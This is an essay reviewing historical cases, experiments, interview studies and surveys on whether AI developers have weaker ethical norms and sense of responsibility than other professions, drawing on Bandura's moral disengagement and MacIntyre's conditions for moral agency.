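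A scandal followed by a statute changed American practice. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, describe how Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the abuses had made headlines. The Act set up a commission to recommend rules and required a local review board to approve federally funded research on human subjects. At least one member of each board had to represent concerns from outside science. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 then set out requirements such as informed consent. Reich told his interviewer that policymakers and professions often act only after scandals like Tuskegee. He hoped that AI scientists would act before they had a scandal of their own.

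The usual example of scientists who did act first is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California. Biologists had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might, for instance, make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford, which included Baltimore, published an open letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments voluntarily. The following February, researchers met at Asilomar and recommended extending the pause while they matched each kind of experiment to suitable containment. In June 1976 the US government issued guidelines that drew heavily on their work.

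Asilomar suggests that a field can acquire norms quickly and pass them on, which counts against Reich's inference that a field lacks norms because it is young. The technique was new, people could only guess at its risks and nobody had yet been hurt, but there were official rules within two years of the letter. Baltimore, who was still chairing meetings on genetics 43 years later, has said that Asilomar set the stage for how biologists approached genome editing.

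Aidinoff and Kaiser think the usual story gives the scientists too much credit. Almost everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist. On the evening the federal government announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do the research at all. A board of citizens then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. The research faced a complete ban if the board could not produce rules the city council would accept. In February 1977 the council unanimously adopted an ordinance that required laboratory inspections and a local biohazards committee, both of which went beyond the federal rules. The biotechnology industry flourished in the city afterwards.

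Three historical episodes cannot support the two historians' conclusion that experts' self-policing is never enough. But another of the three counts against the expectation that older fields are wiser. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission because they might lead to a bomb. Physics was an old and eminent science, but some physicists refused, and Szilard could not compel them. When papers on fission did become scarce in an American journal, Soviet physicists noticed and took it as confirmation that the subject mattered.

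Unlike Szilard, the biologists had a means of enforcement. The 1976 guidelines applied to researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical science, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant. The National Research Act also worked through federal funding. Frontier labs are funded by investors and sales, so AI researchers who copied Asilomar today would lack that means of enforcement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, has already borrowed the name for its Asilomar AI principles. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, count these among the many "industry-driven" sets of principles and use the history of biotechnology to criticise them.

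Reich's premises therefore need amending. Older fields do have stronger rules, but these owe more to scandal, legislation and control of funds than to age. This strengthens his practical case in one respect, because if norms do not simply come with time, someone has to create them.

### From weak norms to weak consciences

None of this shows what individual AI developers feel. He Jiankui went ahead with clinical germline editing three years after leaders in his field had published their view of it. Eric Horvitz has worked since his doctorate in AI, the field said to lack a sense of responsibility. In *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines*, he writes that the rapid spread of AI tools has "deepened my sense of responsibility" for their effects on society, and that he has spent more and more time dealing with those effects. One man's description of himself is slight evidence about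 his colleagues, but the two cases together show that individuals can be less or more responsible than their field's norms suggest.

Still, we can infer something about people's consciences from their profession's norms, because professions teach people what to notice. Medical students learn to talk about autonomy and harm, and a doctor who has spent years among colleagues who ask about consent will probably ask about it herself. Engineers who never hear such questions may not think of them, however kind they are. If so, a lack of norms would make people less morally sensitive without reducing their good will.

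Corrêa and colleagues describe interviews that fit this picture. Researchers questioned developers and managers at three Finnish health-care start-ups, which they chose because they expected ethics to get more attention there than elsewhere. The developers sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way of addressing them. When discussing accountability, one interviewee said, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule." The interviewee may not care, or may have a job that has never included any other responsibility.

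Experiments can help to tell these possibilities apart. If developers are decent people who lack norms, supplying the norms should change what they do.

### What a code of ethics changes

The best-known experiment found no such change. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Everyone imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas on matters such as collecting users' data, reporting a problem and being honest with a customer. For each, they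 chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or for professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

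In the survey by McNamara and colleagues, 40% of experienced developers said they would help to cheat a test, which looks bad for the profession. But the survey described an imaginary job, left the circumstances vague, and gave the dilemmas to nobody outside software. Accountants or car engineers might have done no better. In the same survey, 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important to an organisation's success.

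The lack of an effect is also weaker evidence than later writers have claimed. The comparison group had been told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics. With about 50 people in each group, it would usually miss a true difference of ten percentage points. The researchers also chose dilemmas on which people in a trial run had disagreed, and a short code may help least with those. Most importantly, nobody in the imaginary company enforced the code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that enforcing it and making it part of the organisation's culture did. McNamara and colleagues tested the kind of code that Reich already distrusted, and their result is compatible with his view that norms need penalties behind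 them.

The researchers also wanted to know whether having heard of a real scandal changes people's decisions. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story chose to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the students who recognised the story may follow the news more and differ from their classmates in other ways, and they may also have remembered that the scandal ended badly for the company. Still, the Volkswagen story may have influenced some students whom a page of principles did not.

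### Ethics as a compulsory step

A more forceful approach is to require developers to work through the ethics of a project. In *Ethically Aligned Design*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) studied this approach at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Five teams of four or five undergraduates had to design a futuristic product and apply a nine-step method of ethical decision-making from business ethics. The students disliked the method and cared more about whether their products were useful and workable. But they followed the steps, held discussions they would otherwise have skipped and left a written record of their decisions and reasons.

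The method did not make the teams feel accountable. Some said that accountability did not arise because they were only making prototypes, and others said it lay with the eventual user. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that the requirement had produced more responsible work, but that the effect would end once the outside pressure did. A study of five student teams without a comparison group cannot establish either claim. Their conclusion does, however, describe a familiar kind of professional, who does what a form requires only as long as the form exists.

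Stanford has tried something similar with working researchers. Reich described a pilot scheme at its AI institute, the Ethics and Society Review, which requires anyone seeking a grant to first put the project before a panel from fields such as anthropology, history, medicine and philosophy. The team running it published its findings in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2021. The scheme takes the most effective feature of the biomedical rules, control of funding, and applies it while a project is still a plan and easy to change. It also covers harm to society, whereas an ordinary review board protects study participants.

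Such a scheme provides limited evidence about character. Researchers who need a grant have good reason to cooperate with the panel, so a better proposal may reflect a new awareness of harm or merely a wish to be funded. The scheme also began among academics at a university with a centre for ethics. Reich hoped that industry would adopt the idea, but frontier labs do not need Stanford's approval to get funding.

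In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made the lighter demand that authors include a statement of their work's possible broader impact on society. The following year it moved the subject to a checklist. Researchers have usually finished the work by the time they submit a paper, so a thoughtful statement may come too late to change anything, though it can show that an author is able to imagine a harm when asked. A perfunctory statement is harder to interpret, because the author may not care about the impact on society or may see no connection between it and a proof or an algorithm.

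### Developers who think ethics does not concern them

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University studied people in the second position. They began by observing a technology organisation that was trying to introduce "responsible AI" (RAI), the industry's term for checking systems for unfairness and other harms. The organisation had a governance team, templates, training and personal coaching. Over about 22 hours of observation in 2023, the researchers still saw data scientists skip the sections on fairness, or fill in templates afterwards to satisfy clients. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was that the project had none.

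The study covered one organisation, and the researchers could take notes but not make recordings. Still, it suggests that institutions alone are not enough. The norms were in place and managers sometimes asked for the paperwork, but the data scientists did not think through the ethical issues. The researchers suspected that data scientists had come to associate AI ethics with race and gender through news coverage, so people whose projects involved neither concluded that they had nothing to worry about.

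They then built a program that uses a language model to write short, disturbing stories about a developer's own product. In one example, an AI system that schedules lift repairs postpones maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift becomes unreliable, the one employee who depends on it complains in vain, and it traps him for hours during the annual shareholder meeting. The stories were meant to be concrete, severe and surprising, unlike the generic warnings a language model writes when simply asked for examples of harm.

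To test them, Nahar and colleagues recruited 29 practitioners with advertisements that emphasised evaluating machine-learning models in general, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about ethics. Each participant first looked for possible harms in a project of their own without using any stories, then did a similar task with either the generic or the disturbing stories.

| | Generic stories | Disturbing stories |
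|---|---|---|
| Average time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on tools that generate code, said at the start that he did not really believe in responsible AI and that racial bias in predicting reoffending had nothing to do with his field. He spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. He first found the stories implausible, but later accepted that his system might poorly serve programmers who did not work in English, and said at the end that he had not known such things counted.

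The gap between the two kinds of story is large for such a small study, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the more conscientious people ended up in one group. But participants were thinking aloud while a researcher watched, and extra minutes can come from confusion as well as reflection. The study also has little evidence on the most important outcome, whether anyone later built a better product. Two months later, the team wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read the disturbing stories all described changes, such as stricter checks on training data, while the three who had read the generic ones had mostly done little. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

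A few short stories about their own work led people who had dismissed the subject to find harms they had missed minutes earlier. This matters for the immaturity claim because indifference to other people would probably not change so quickly, but a gap in moral sensitivity might, particularly if nobody had ever asked these developers about harms in terms they recognised. However, the participants were ordinary data scientists and engineers, not staff at a frontier lab, many of whom have heard about the dangers of their work for years and continued it.

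## What developers say about their own responsibility

A developer may recognize a danger and still regard it as the customer's problem. Since about 2019, several research teams have interviewed AI developers about their responsibility for such dangers. Some of the answers resemble what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, meaning ways of thinking that let people violate their own standards without feeling at fault.

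### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Bandura, who taught at Stanford, thought people usually keep to their moral standards because they expect to feel guilty if they break them. In *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986) and later work, he argued that people can switch this guilt off by thinking differently about the act, their part in it, its effects or its victims. He described eight ways they do this. The software examples below are invented.

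| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral justification: a worthy purpose excuses the act | "This tool will save lives, so we needn't ask patients before using their records." |
| Euphemistic labelling: mild words disguise the act | A team makes a subscription almost impossible to cancel and calls the design "retention". |
| Advantageous comparison: something worse makes the act look minor | "At least we don't sell the data, like our competitor." |
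| Displacement of responsibility: someone in authority decided | "The product manager approved it." |
| Diffusion of responsibility: so many people took part that nobody feels at fault | "Forty of us worked on that model. I only cleaned the data." |
| Disregarding or distorting the consequences | A team never checks how often its fraud detector freezes innocent people's accounts. |
| Dehumanisation: the victims seem less than human | Engineers refer to wrongly rejected loan applicants as "noise". |
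| Attribution of blame: the victims brought it on themselves | "They should have read the terms of service." |

Bandura's theory complicates the immaturity claim, because people need moral standards before they can disengage from them. A developer who says "the product manager approved it" to avoid feeling guilty already has a conscience. But a developer who has never thought about the users could say the same thing, and so could one whose product manager really did make the decision. Bandura's theory is about how such thoughts help people avoid guilt, but an interviewer hears only what the developer says.

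### Health-care developers in the United States

Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2023), in *Not in my AI*, looked for moral disengagement among people who build software that makes predictions about patients. Between July 2019 and July 2020 they held hour-long video interviews with 40 people, just over half of those they approached. Most worked for health-care software companies, and the rest for general software companies, insurers or hospitals. Sixteen were senior managers. The interviewers asked about the products' benefits, harms and regulation, but not directly about responsibility, so any comments about it were unprompted.

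Nichol and colleagues found eight kinds of statement that distanced the speaker from a harm. They do not match Bandura's eight one for one. In four of them, interviewees played down the risk by saying that the harms were no different in health care than elsewhere, that medicine without the software was worse, that the benefits justified the risks, or that the danger lay in types of AI other than their own. In the other four, interviewees played down their own role by saying that the clinician makes the decision, that the trouble comes from how others use the product, that the matter was outside their job, or that regulation would prevent the harm. One compared the software to a cartoon dog that points the way, leaving the clinician to look at the patient.

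Other interviewees accepted responsibility readily. One, discussing software that decides whether to pay insurance claims, said that the data scientist sets the threshold for a decision and has "tremendous powers" because the people in charge do not really understand the setting. This interviewee would rather see claims paid than denied, and would tune the program accordingly. Another had steered a separate team away from building predictions around cost, which could lead to irrelevant or slightly harmful results. Both recognised that a technical choice was also a moral one and considered it theirs to make. Few of the others who recognised such choices described doing anything about them.

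In a later analysis of the 40 interviews, 70% of participants made at least one statement showing moral engagement. Most of these statements showed awareness of a moral issue, and only some went further, for example by accepting responsibility. In Rest's terms, the interviewees were more often sensitive to moral questions than motivated to act on them. But the 2023 article reported that almost all the statements showing awareness also acknowledged some responsibility, or at least recognised that developers could cause harm. The interviews were the same, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers sorted the statements.

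Nichol and colleagues' sorting also affects what counts as disengagement. One interviewee recalled that "we raised that to the company", and that after talking it over they felt more or less satisfied because federal laws prohibited what they feared. Nichol and colleagues classify this as disengagement, using it as their example of relying on regulation to prevent harm. Yet most people would want a conscientious developer to raise a worry with their employer. The same person appears among the engaged speakers for saying that they probably would not work at the company if they thought its products did not benefit patients.

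Some of the statements may also be true. A developer who finds a doctor's gut feeling more frightening than a computer's prediction might be right that the gut feeling is wrong more often. Nichol and colleagues say they make no claim about psychological processes, so their list is better evidence of what developers say than of whether developers' consciences are working.

Almost nobody made both engaged and disengaged statements. The researchers do not know why the two groups differed, but suggest that education, role or experience of health care might matter. These 40 people in the same line of work differed so much that a single judgment of developers' sense of responsibility would be wrong about many of them.

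### Harms that seem to belong to the job

The Finnish researchers who made student teams follow an ethical method also interviewed eight professionals working on three health-care prototypes: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-recognition tool to help with diagnosis, and an indoor navigation system. None of the prototype teams had discussed how their system might affect the people concerned (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019, *Implementing Ethics in AI*).

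The developers considered only physical harm relevant and thought their systems could not cause any. One person on the marginalisation project acknowledged that the tool might affect how a region distributed its funds or lead a school to take useless action, "but no one is going to die because of it". The diagnostic tool could affect whether someone learned that they had a memory illness. Its developers thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user and stress that the system did not make the formal diagnosis.

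The same people felt accountable for protecting sensitive data and regarded writing error-free software as a professional responsibility, and they had established ways of doing both. They could also imagine their systems harming society, but had no comparable way of dealing with that. Vakkuri and colleagues therefore blame the neglect partly on a lack of methods. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed had methods to follow and still skipped steps.

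The word "ethics" may put some developers off. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not do so. Yet all five companies were concerned about whether developers could see how a system worked, a standard topic in AI ethics, and three had taken clear action on it. One chief technology officer tried to avoid the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently and may decide that it has nothing to do with their work. Developers who say they don't consider ethics may therefore be addressing some ethical issues under another name.

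The development lead at a medical software company said that strict regulation made staff think about ethics even less, because the requirements were already clear. The researchers concluded that regulation raises developers' awareness of ethical issues, but this remark suggests almost the opposite. Patients may still be safer, and the staff may work conscientiously even if, like the invented engineer Karin, they rarely ask what the rules are for.

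A more recent study found people who felt responsible but did not know how to act on it. For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), Fantus, Li and colleagues held two focus groups in 2024 with 13 people from five US academic institutions. Seven were graduate students or research assistants, five were research faculty and one was a programmer. Several worried that their models would work badly for Black or Asian patients, or that inaccurate predictions would hurt people. But most had learned what they knew about ethics from papers, social media, supervisors or seminars. One said that developers "are the ones expected to think about ethics" without receiving the tools or training to do it properly. Another was "not really focused on ethics" and preferred to work on accuracy.

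One participant had studied ethics at medical school but never paid attention to it in machine-learning research until journal reviewers, who could reject a paper, raised it. This is relevant to Reich's comparison with medicine because the participant already had some of the training that critics would like AI developers to have. A single case proves little, but this one suggests that moral sensitivity depends on the setting as well as the person.

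The academics also suspected large technology companies of acting irresponsibly by pushing models into hospitals for profit and avoiding privacy rules that universities have to obey. They may be right, but nobody from those companies was there to respond.

### Passing responsibility along

In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) asked more directly who should be held responsible for what AI does. They interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. About three-quarters were men. The interviews took place before September 2019 and averaged 48 minutes. The participants' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

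Every interviewee called ethics a critical part of the work, and named other people who were responsible for it. Many pointed first to the law. One said that an organisation using data first asks whether something is legal, whereas the question of whether it is ethical is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Others relied on their employer's values. One praised their company as "highly, highly ethical" and said its motto drove its operations, but could not remember what the motto stood for. The interviewees also assigned much of the responsibility to clients, because clients commissioned the work and set its goals. Once a product was in use, they assigned responsibility to its users, and one compared their company to a gunmaker whose customer shoots somebody. They even assigned responsibility to the machine, which might go on learning in ways its makers had not foreseen.

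Orr and Davis note that the interviewees also kept some responsibility for themselves. Clients told them what to build but seldom understood the technology well enough to say how, so many decisions fell to the developers whether they wanted them or not. One admitted that developers often make trade-offs "naively" and fail to understand what they mean for other people. This admission suggests that the interviewee was not only looking for excuses.

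The interviewees may also have described accurately who had power over the work. An employee who says "ultimately, it's up to the client" may be displacing responsibility, in Bandura's sense, or simply describing a contract. The remark is an excuse if the speaker had a real choice and uses the client's authority to avoid thinking about it. To tell which, an interviewer would need to know what decisions were open to that person, and people working under confidentiality agreements were often reluctant to give such details.

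Engineers build most AI systems out of existing modules, which makes it even easier to pass responsibility along. In 2023, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus reported on interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were not within their power, ability or duty to answer. They tended to see the work as belonging to the next or previous person in the supply chain. For example, the developer of a face-detection module might leave worries about surveillance to whoever builds a product with it, while the product's builder assumes that the developer has already checked for bias. Both may be acting in good faith, but neither examines the harm. Philosophers call this difficulty of assigning blame the problem of many hands.

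Many of the developers in these studies accept responsibility for what they know how to control, such as faulty code and insecure data, but see the effects on society as someone else's responsibility. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), based on interviews with 17 AI developers, found that those who judged actions by their consequences typically saw accountability as a mechanism for quality assurance. These developers have a sense of responsibility, but it covers less than critics think it should. The person who would tune an insurance program in favour of claimants is an exception, because they treated a technical setting as a decision about other people's lives.

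### Ethical choices that look technical

Tricia Griffin, a lecturer in ethics at Maastricht University, found the same blind spot in a more varied group. For her doctorate, she interviewed 40 AI developers around the world between February and October 2022, promising them anonymity and asking them to speak only for themselves. They described themselves and most of their colleagues as well-intentioned. When they acknowledged that AI had caused harm, they attributed it to a lack of knowledge or experience rather than malice.

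Seventeen of the 40 developers said their occupation was neither ethical nor unethical. Some explained that the field was too new for anyone to have settled the question, which is close to Reich's own explanation for the field's weak norms. Others said an algorithm is only a tool and everything depends on how people use it. Yet the work the developers described involved many moral choices, including which data to keep, what a system should aim for, and how much safety to give up for more fairness, though they often didn't call these choices ethical.

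Many also had more power than the Australian interviews might suggest. Griffin asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a product already in use, to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could take the matter to a manager, and seven said they could not. When she asked what developers in their position ought to be able to do, about half of those who answered wanted only to be able to raise the matter with someone else. This could be a way of avoiding responsibility, but it could also be good judgement, because switching off a system that people rely on can hurt them. Few hospitals, for example, would want a junior engineer to do it alone.

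Of the 37 people Griffin asked, 27 said that at some time in the previous five years they had not known the ethical thing to do with a model or dataset. When asked where they had turned or would turn for help, 15 of the 40 mentioned colleagues, 11 mentioned managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, which fits the result of McNamara and colleagues' experiment. Only one person would have asked the community affected by the system.

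Four developers had a different problem. They knew what was right but could not do it. Three of them left the team or the company. More lessons in ethics would not have solved the problem for these four, because they had already seen the moral question and formed a view on it.

Griffin's view of developers is fairly sympathetic. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she distinguishes the cliché of powerful, arrogant chief executives from the people who write the programs. She says developers compartmentalise, but in her experience "they realise that they have ethical agency". She thinks the companies or chief executives that put a system into use should bear legal responsibility, but that developers should still have to account for their own choices.

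### MacIntyre's conditions and four excuses

Griffin later used the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's ideas to ask when someone in an occupation can count as a moral agent, a person whom others can properly hold responsible. Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, applied these ideas to existing studies of developers. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), which summarises the article, MacIntyre's framework sets three conditions:

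1. People see themselves as more than the role they fill at work.
2. They belong to a community with whom they can discuss their moral choices.
3. Their working environment allows them to act on their judgement.

*Excuses, excuses* concludes that developers do see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but that they lack a strong community to examine their choices and their workplaces often make it hard to act well. Community and workplace are institutional conditions, so a developer could lack support from either without any fault of character.

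The Devdiscourse article still holds developers responsible, and it rejects four excuses they give. The first is that they intended a different use, and the article replies that people who foresee misuse should design against it. The second is that they could not have known what would happen, but the article says those who select the data are well placed to anticipate problems. The third is that their employer made them do it, and the article replies that employees under orders still choose many of the settings. The fourth is that the harm was an inevitable part of progress, but the article argues that an inevitable harm calls for more effort to reduce it.

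These four excuses are more convincing in some jobs than in others. A developer who builds a tool for sorting job applications can predict how employers will use it, but someone who writes a general-purpose module can't foresee every product that will include it, although some misuse is easy to imagine. An engineer who can choose between two thresholds has some discretion, but perhaps not enough to make a harmful product safe. The excuses are therefore better seen as claims to check in each case than as signs of bad faith.

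The article reports no new interviews. According to Devdiscourse, it draws on 12 earlier studies, so its agreement with their findings is not independent support for them.

### How much interviews can show

Together, these studies covered fewer than 200 people. The researchers were looking for the range of things developers say, and small samples can do that well. Griffin, for instance, stopped finding new themes after 35 interviews. But her figure of 17 developers with the authority to pause a project does not mean that a similar share of all developers have it. Questionnaires, which put the same questions to many more people, are better for estimating such shares.

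The volunteers may also have been more interested in ethics than other developers, since someone bored by the subject will probably decline a 45-minute conversation about it. Nichol and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about products instead of responsibility, but this makes silence hard to interpret. An interviewee who never mentioned responsibility may have felt none, or may have been waiting to be asked about it.

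Interviewees also know which answers sound good, so the unanimous agreement in Australia and Finland that ethics matters is weak evidence of conscience. Unflattering remarks deserve more weight because people have less reason to invent them. When a developer says that harm short of death is not a serious concern, or that ethics comes after the law, the remark probably reflects something about how people in that workplace talk. Even so, it may not predict what the speaker would do if a particular user were in danger.

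Developers' answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, researchers gave machine-learning developers group exercises in designing hypothetical health-care systems and prompted them to imagine being among the people affected. The results suggested that such exercises encourage developers to think about the consequences for others. Developers may therefore seem more thoughtful in these exercises than they are in their daily work, and a plain question about responsibility may not show how thoughtful they can be with some help.

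The hardest limit to overcome is that these interviews provide little evidence about the people most critics have in mind. Most took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the more recent focus groups involved academics. None of the studies was designed to sample staff at frontier labs, though a few may be among the anonymous participants. Frontier developers may need different excuses from those that Nichol and colleagues heard. A developer would find it difficult to say "Not in my AI" at a company whose chief executive warns that its product could be catastrophic, but could still say that the benefits justify the risks.

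## How developers' values compare with other people's

Researchers have tested whether developers have a weaker sense of responsibility than other people by giving developers and the public the same questionnaire, or by questioning the same trainee engineers several years apart. None of the studies in this section compares staff at frontier labs with people of similar age, sex, education, pay and country who do other work. The studies cover broader groups, such as people who publish AI research, and not all the differences they report are unfavorable to developers.

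### AI practitioners and the American public

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed three groups in the United States: a sample matched to the national census (516 people), crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labelling data for AI systems (607), and AI practitioners (140). These counts exclude people who failed more than one attention check. The researchers found most of the practitioners through a call on Twitter and the rest through mailing lists at a large technology company.

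Respondents first chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. In the census-matched sample of the public, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. Their lower figure for performance does not fit the stereotype of developers who care only whether a system works.

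Everyone then rated the importance of particular values in four imaginary systems, which predicted whether a patient had a disease, predicted whether an applicant would repay a loan, matched adverts to viewers, or recommended films. This time, practitioners gave lower ratings to privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency, even after Jakesch and colleagues allowed for sex, race, age, education, politics and several other characteristics. The largest gap, for accountability, was about half the size of the gap between people's ratings for the medical system and for the film recommender.

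The practitioners chose fairness more often in one task and rated it lower in the other. The two results are compatible, because someone can put fairness ahead of other values and still think no value matters very much when a computer chooses a film. Both tasks come closest to what Rest called moral judgement, since people said which considerations should count and by how much. Neither task tested whether they would notice unfairness in their own product.

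These differences would be a deficit only if the public's answers were the right ones. Jakesch and colleagues warn against assuming this, since what most people in a sample prefer does not establish what people ought to prefer. A critic who took the public as the standard would also have to fault practitioners for caring too much about fairness. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness.

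Practitioners may have given lower ratings because they care less, because they know more about what can go wrong in each system, or because they reserve "extremely important" for fewer things. Familiarity with machine learning did not by itself predict lower ratings, which is weak evidence against the idea that technical knowledge makes people callous. Familiarity with user-experience research, the study of how people use a product, predicted higher ratings for most values. Watching users struggle may make people care more about them, or people who already care may choose that kind of work.

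### AI researchers and the British public

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies, about 4% of the number invited. The respondents worked in 92 countries, 81% were men, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The team reused questions from surveys of the UK public to compare the two groups' answers.

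The researchers were far more hopeful about AI than the public. Among them, 87% thought its benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But people who think a technology is useless rarely choose to work on it, so much of this gap could exist even if working in AI changed no one's mind.

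The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of the list. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. If moral sensitivity includes noticing that a technology can hurt people, these answers show no general lack of it. But they are a weak test, because ticking a harm on a list is easier than spotting one in your own project, as practitioners discovered when they read Nahar and colleagues' disturbing stories.

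The UCL team also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system is released. Fewer people named problems closer to the researchers' own field, such as the concentration of power (3.9%), the profit motive (3.2%) or irresponsibility by developers or users (3.0%). O'Donovan and colleagues see "some evidence" here of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. Developers in the interview studies often divided responsibility the same way.

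Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe or irreversible harm. The question asked for a single worry, so the share who worried about existential risk may be higher. The answers also date from two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

However, two thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because people who develop a technology have often left responsibility to its users. The researchers' agreement shows that they support accountability, but not that they feel responsible themselves. A university researcher who proves theorems about neural networks could agree while taking "the people who create AI systems" to mean employees of a company like Meta.

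The team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), records a disagreement between researchers and the public over who should ensure that people use AI safely. When YouGov recently asked people in Britain who was most to blame for a breach by a rogue AI system, between 55% and 58% of each age group chose the AI company. Between 10% and 14% of the younger groups chose the individual researchers or engineers, as did 21% of people over 65. On this question, developers who blame their employer agree with most of the public, though they may still be partly responsible themselves.

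Some reported gaps are smaller than they look. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of academic researchers, 43% of industry researchers and 37% of the UK public wanted companies to train AI only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of both the public and the academics wanted this restriction.

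Tech Brew (2025) drew the opposite contrast from the same survey, reporting that 25% of people in the AI industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the public. That gap also almost disappears when undecided respondents are excluded.

Some attitudes seem to vary with a person's employer. In the UCL survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were no less likely to want regulators to consider how AI affects different groups. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. Industry experts may trust companies because they can see the precautions companies take,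 or because distrusting companies would make them uncomfortable. Pew's question measures trust in institutions, which is not one of Rest's components.

O'Donovan and colleagues note that both the experts and the public in Pew's survey wanted more regulation. People who wanted to escape responsibility would be unlikely to ask for rules, though some experts may have wanted rules mainly for their competitors. The UCL team also describes a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. This comes closer to moral motivation, because members had to say which goal should take priority. But they were describing their priorities in general, not making a decision that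 affected their own projects.

### What happens to engineers in training

Tracking people over time can show whether their concern for the public grows as they enter a technical profession. In *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 245 American engineering students who started in 2003 at MIT, Smith College, Olin College of Engineering and the University of Massachusetts. In their first and third years, she asked them to rate how important various things were to a successful career, with 5 meaning "very important".

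| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |

She also asked the students how much they personally valued improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need. Their average rating across the four fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth.

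These questions are mostly about moral motivation, since they ask what matters to people, but the pattern in the table is also relevant to sensitivity. Although the students still thought ethical responsibilities were important, they had become much less interested in how people use machines, which an engineer needs to know to recognise when those responsibilities apply.

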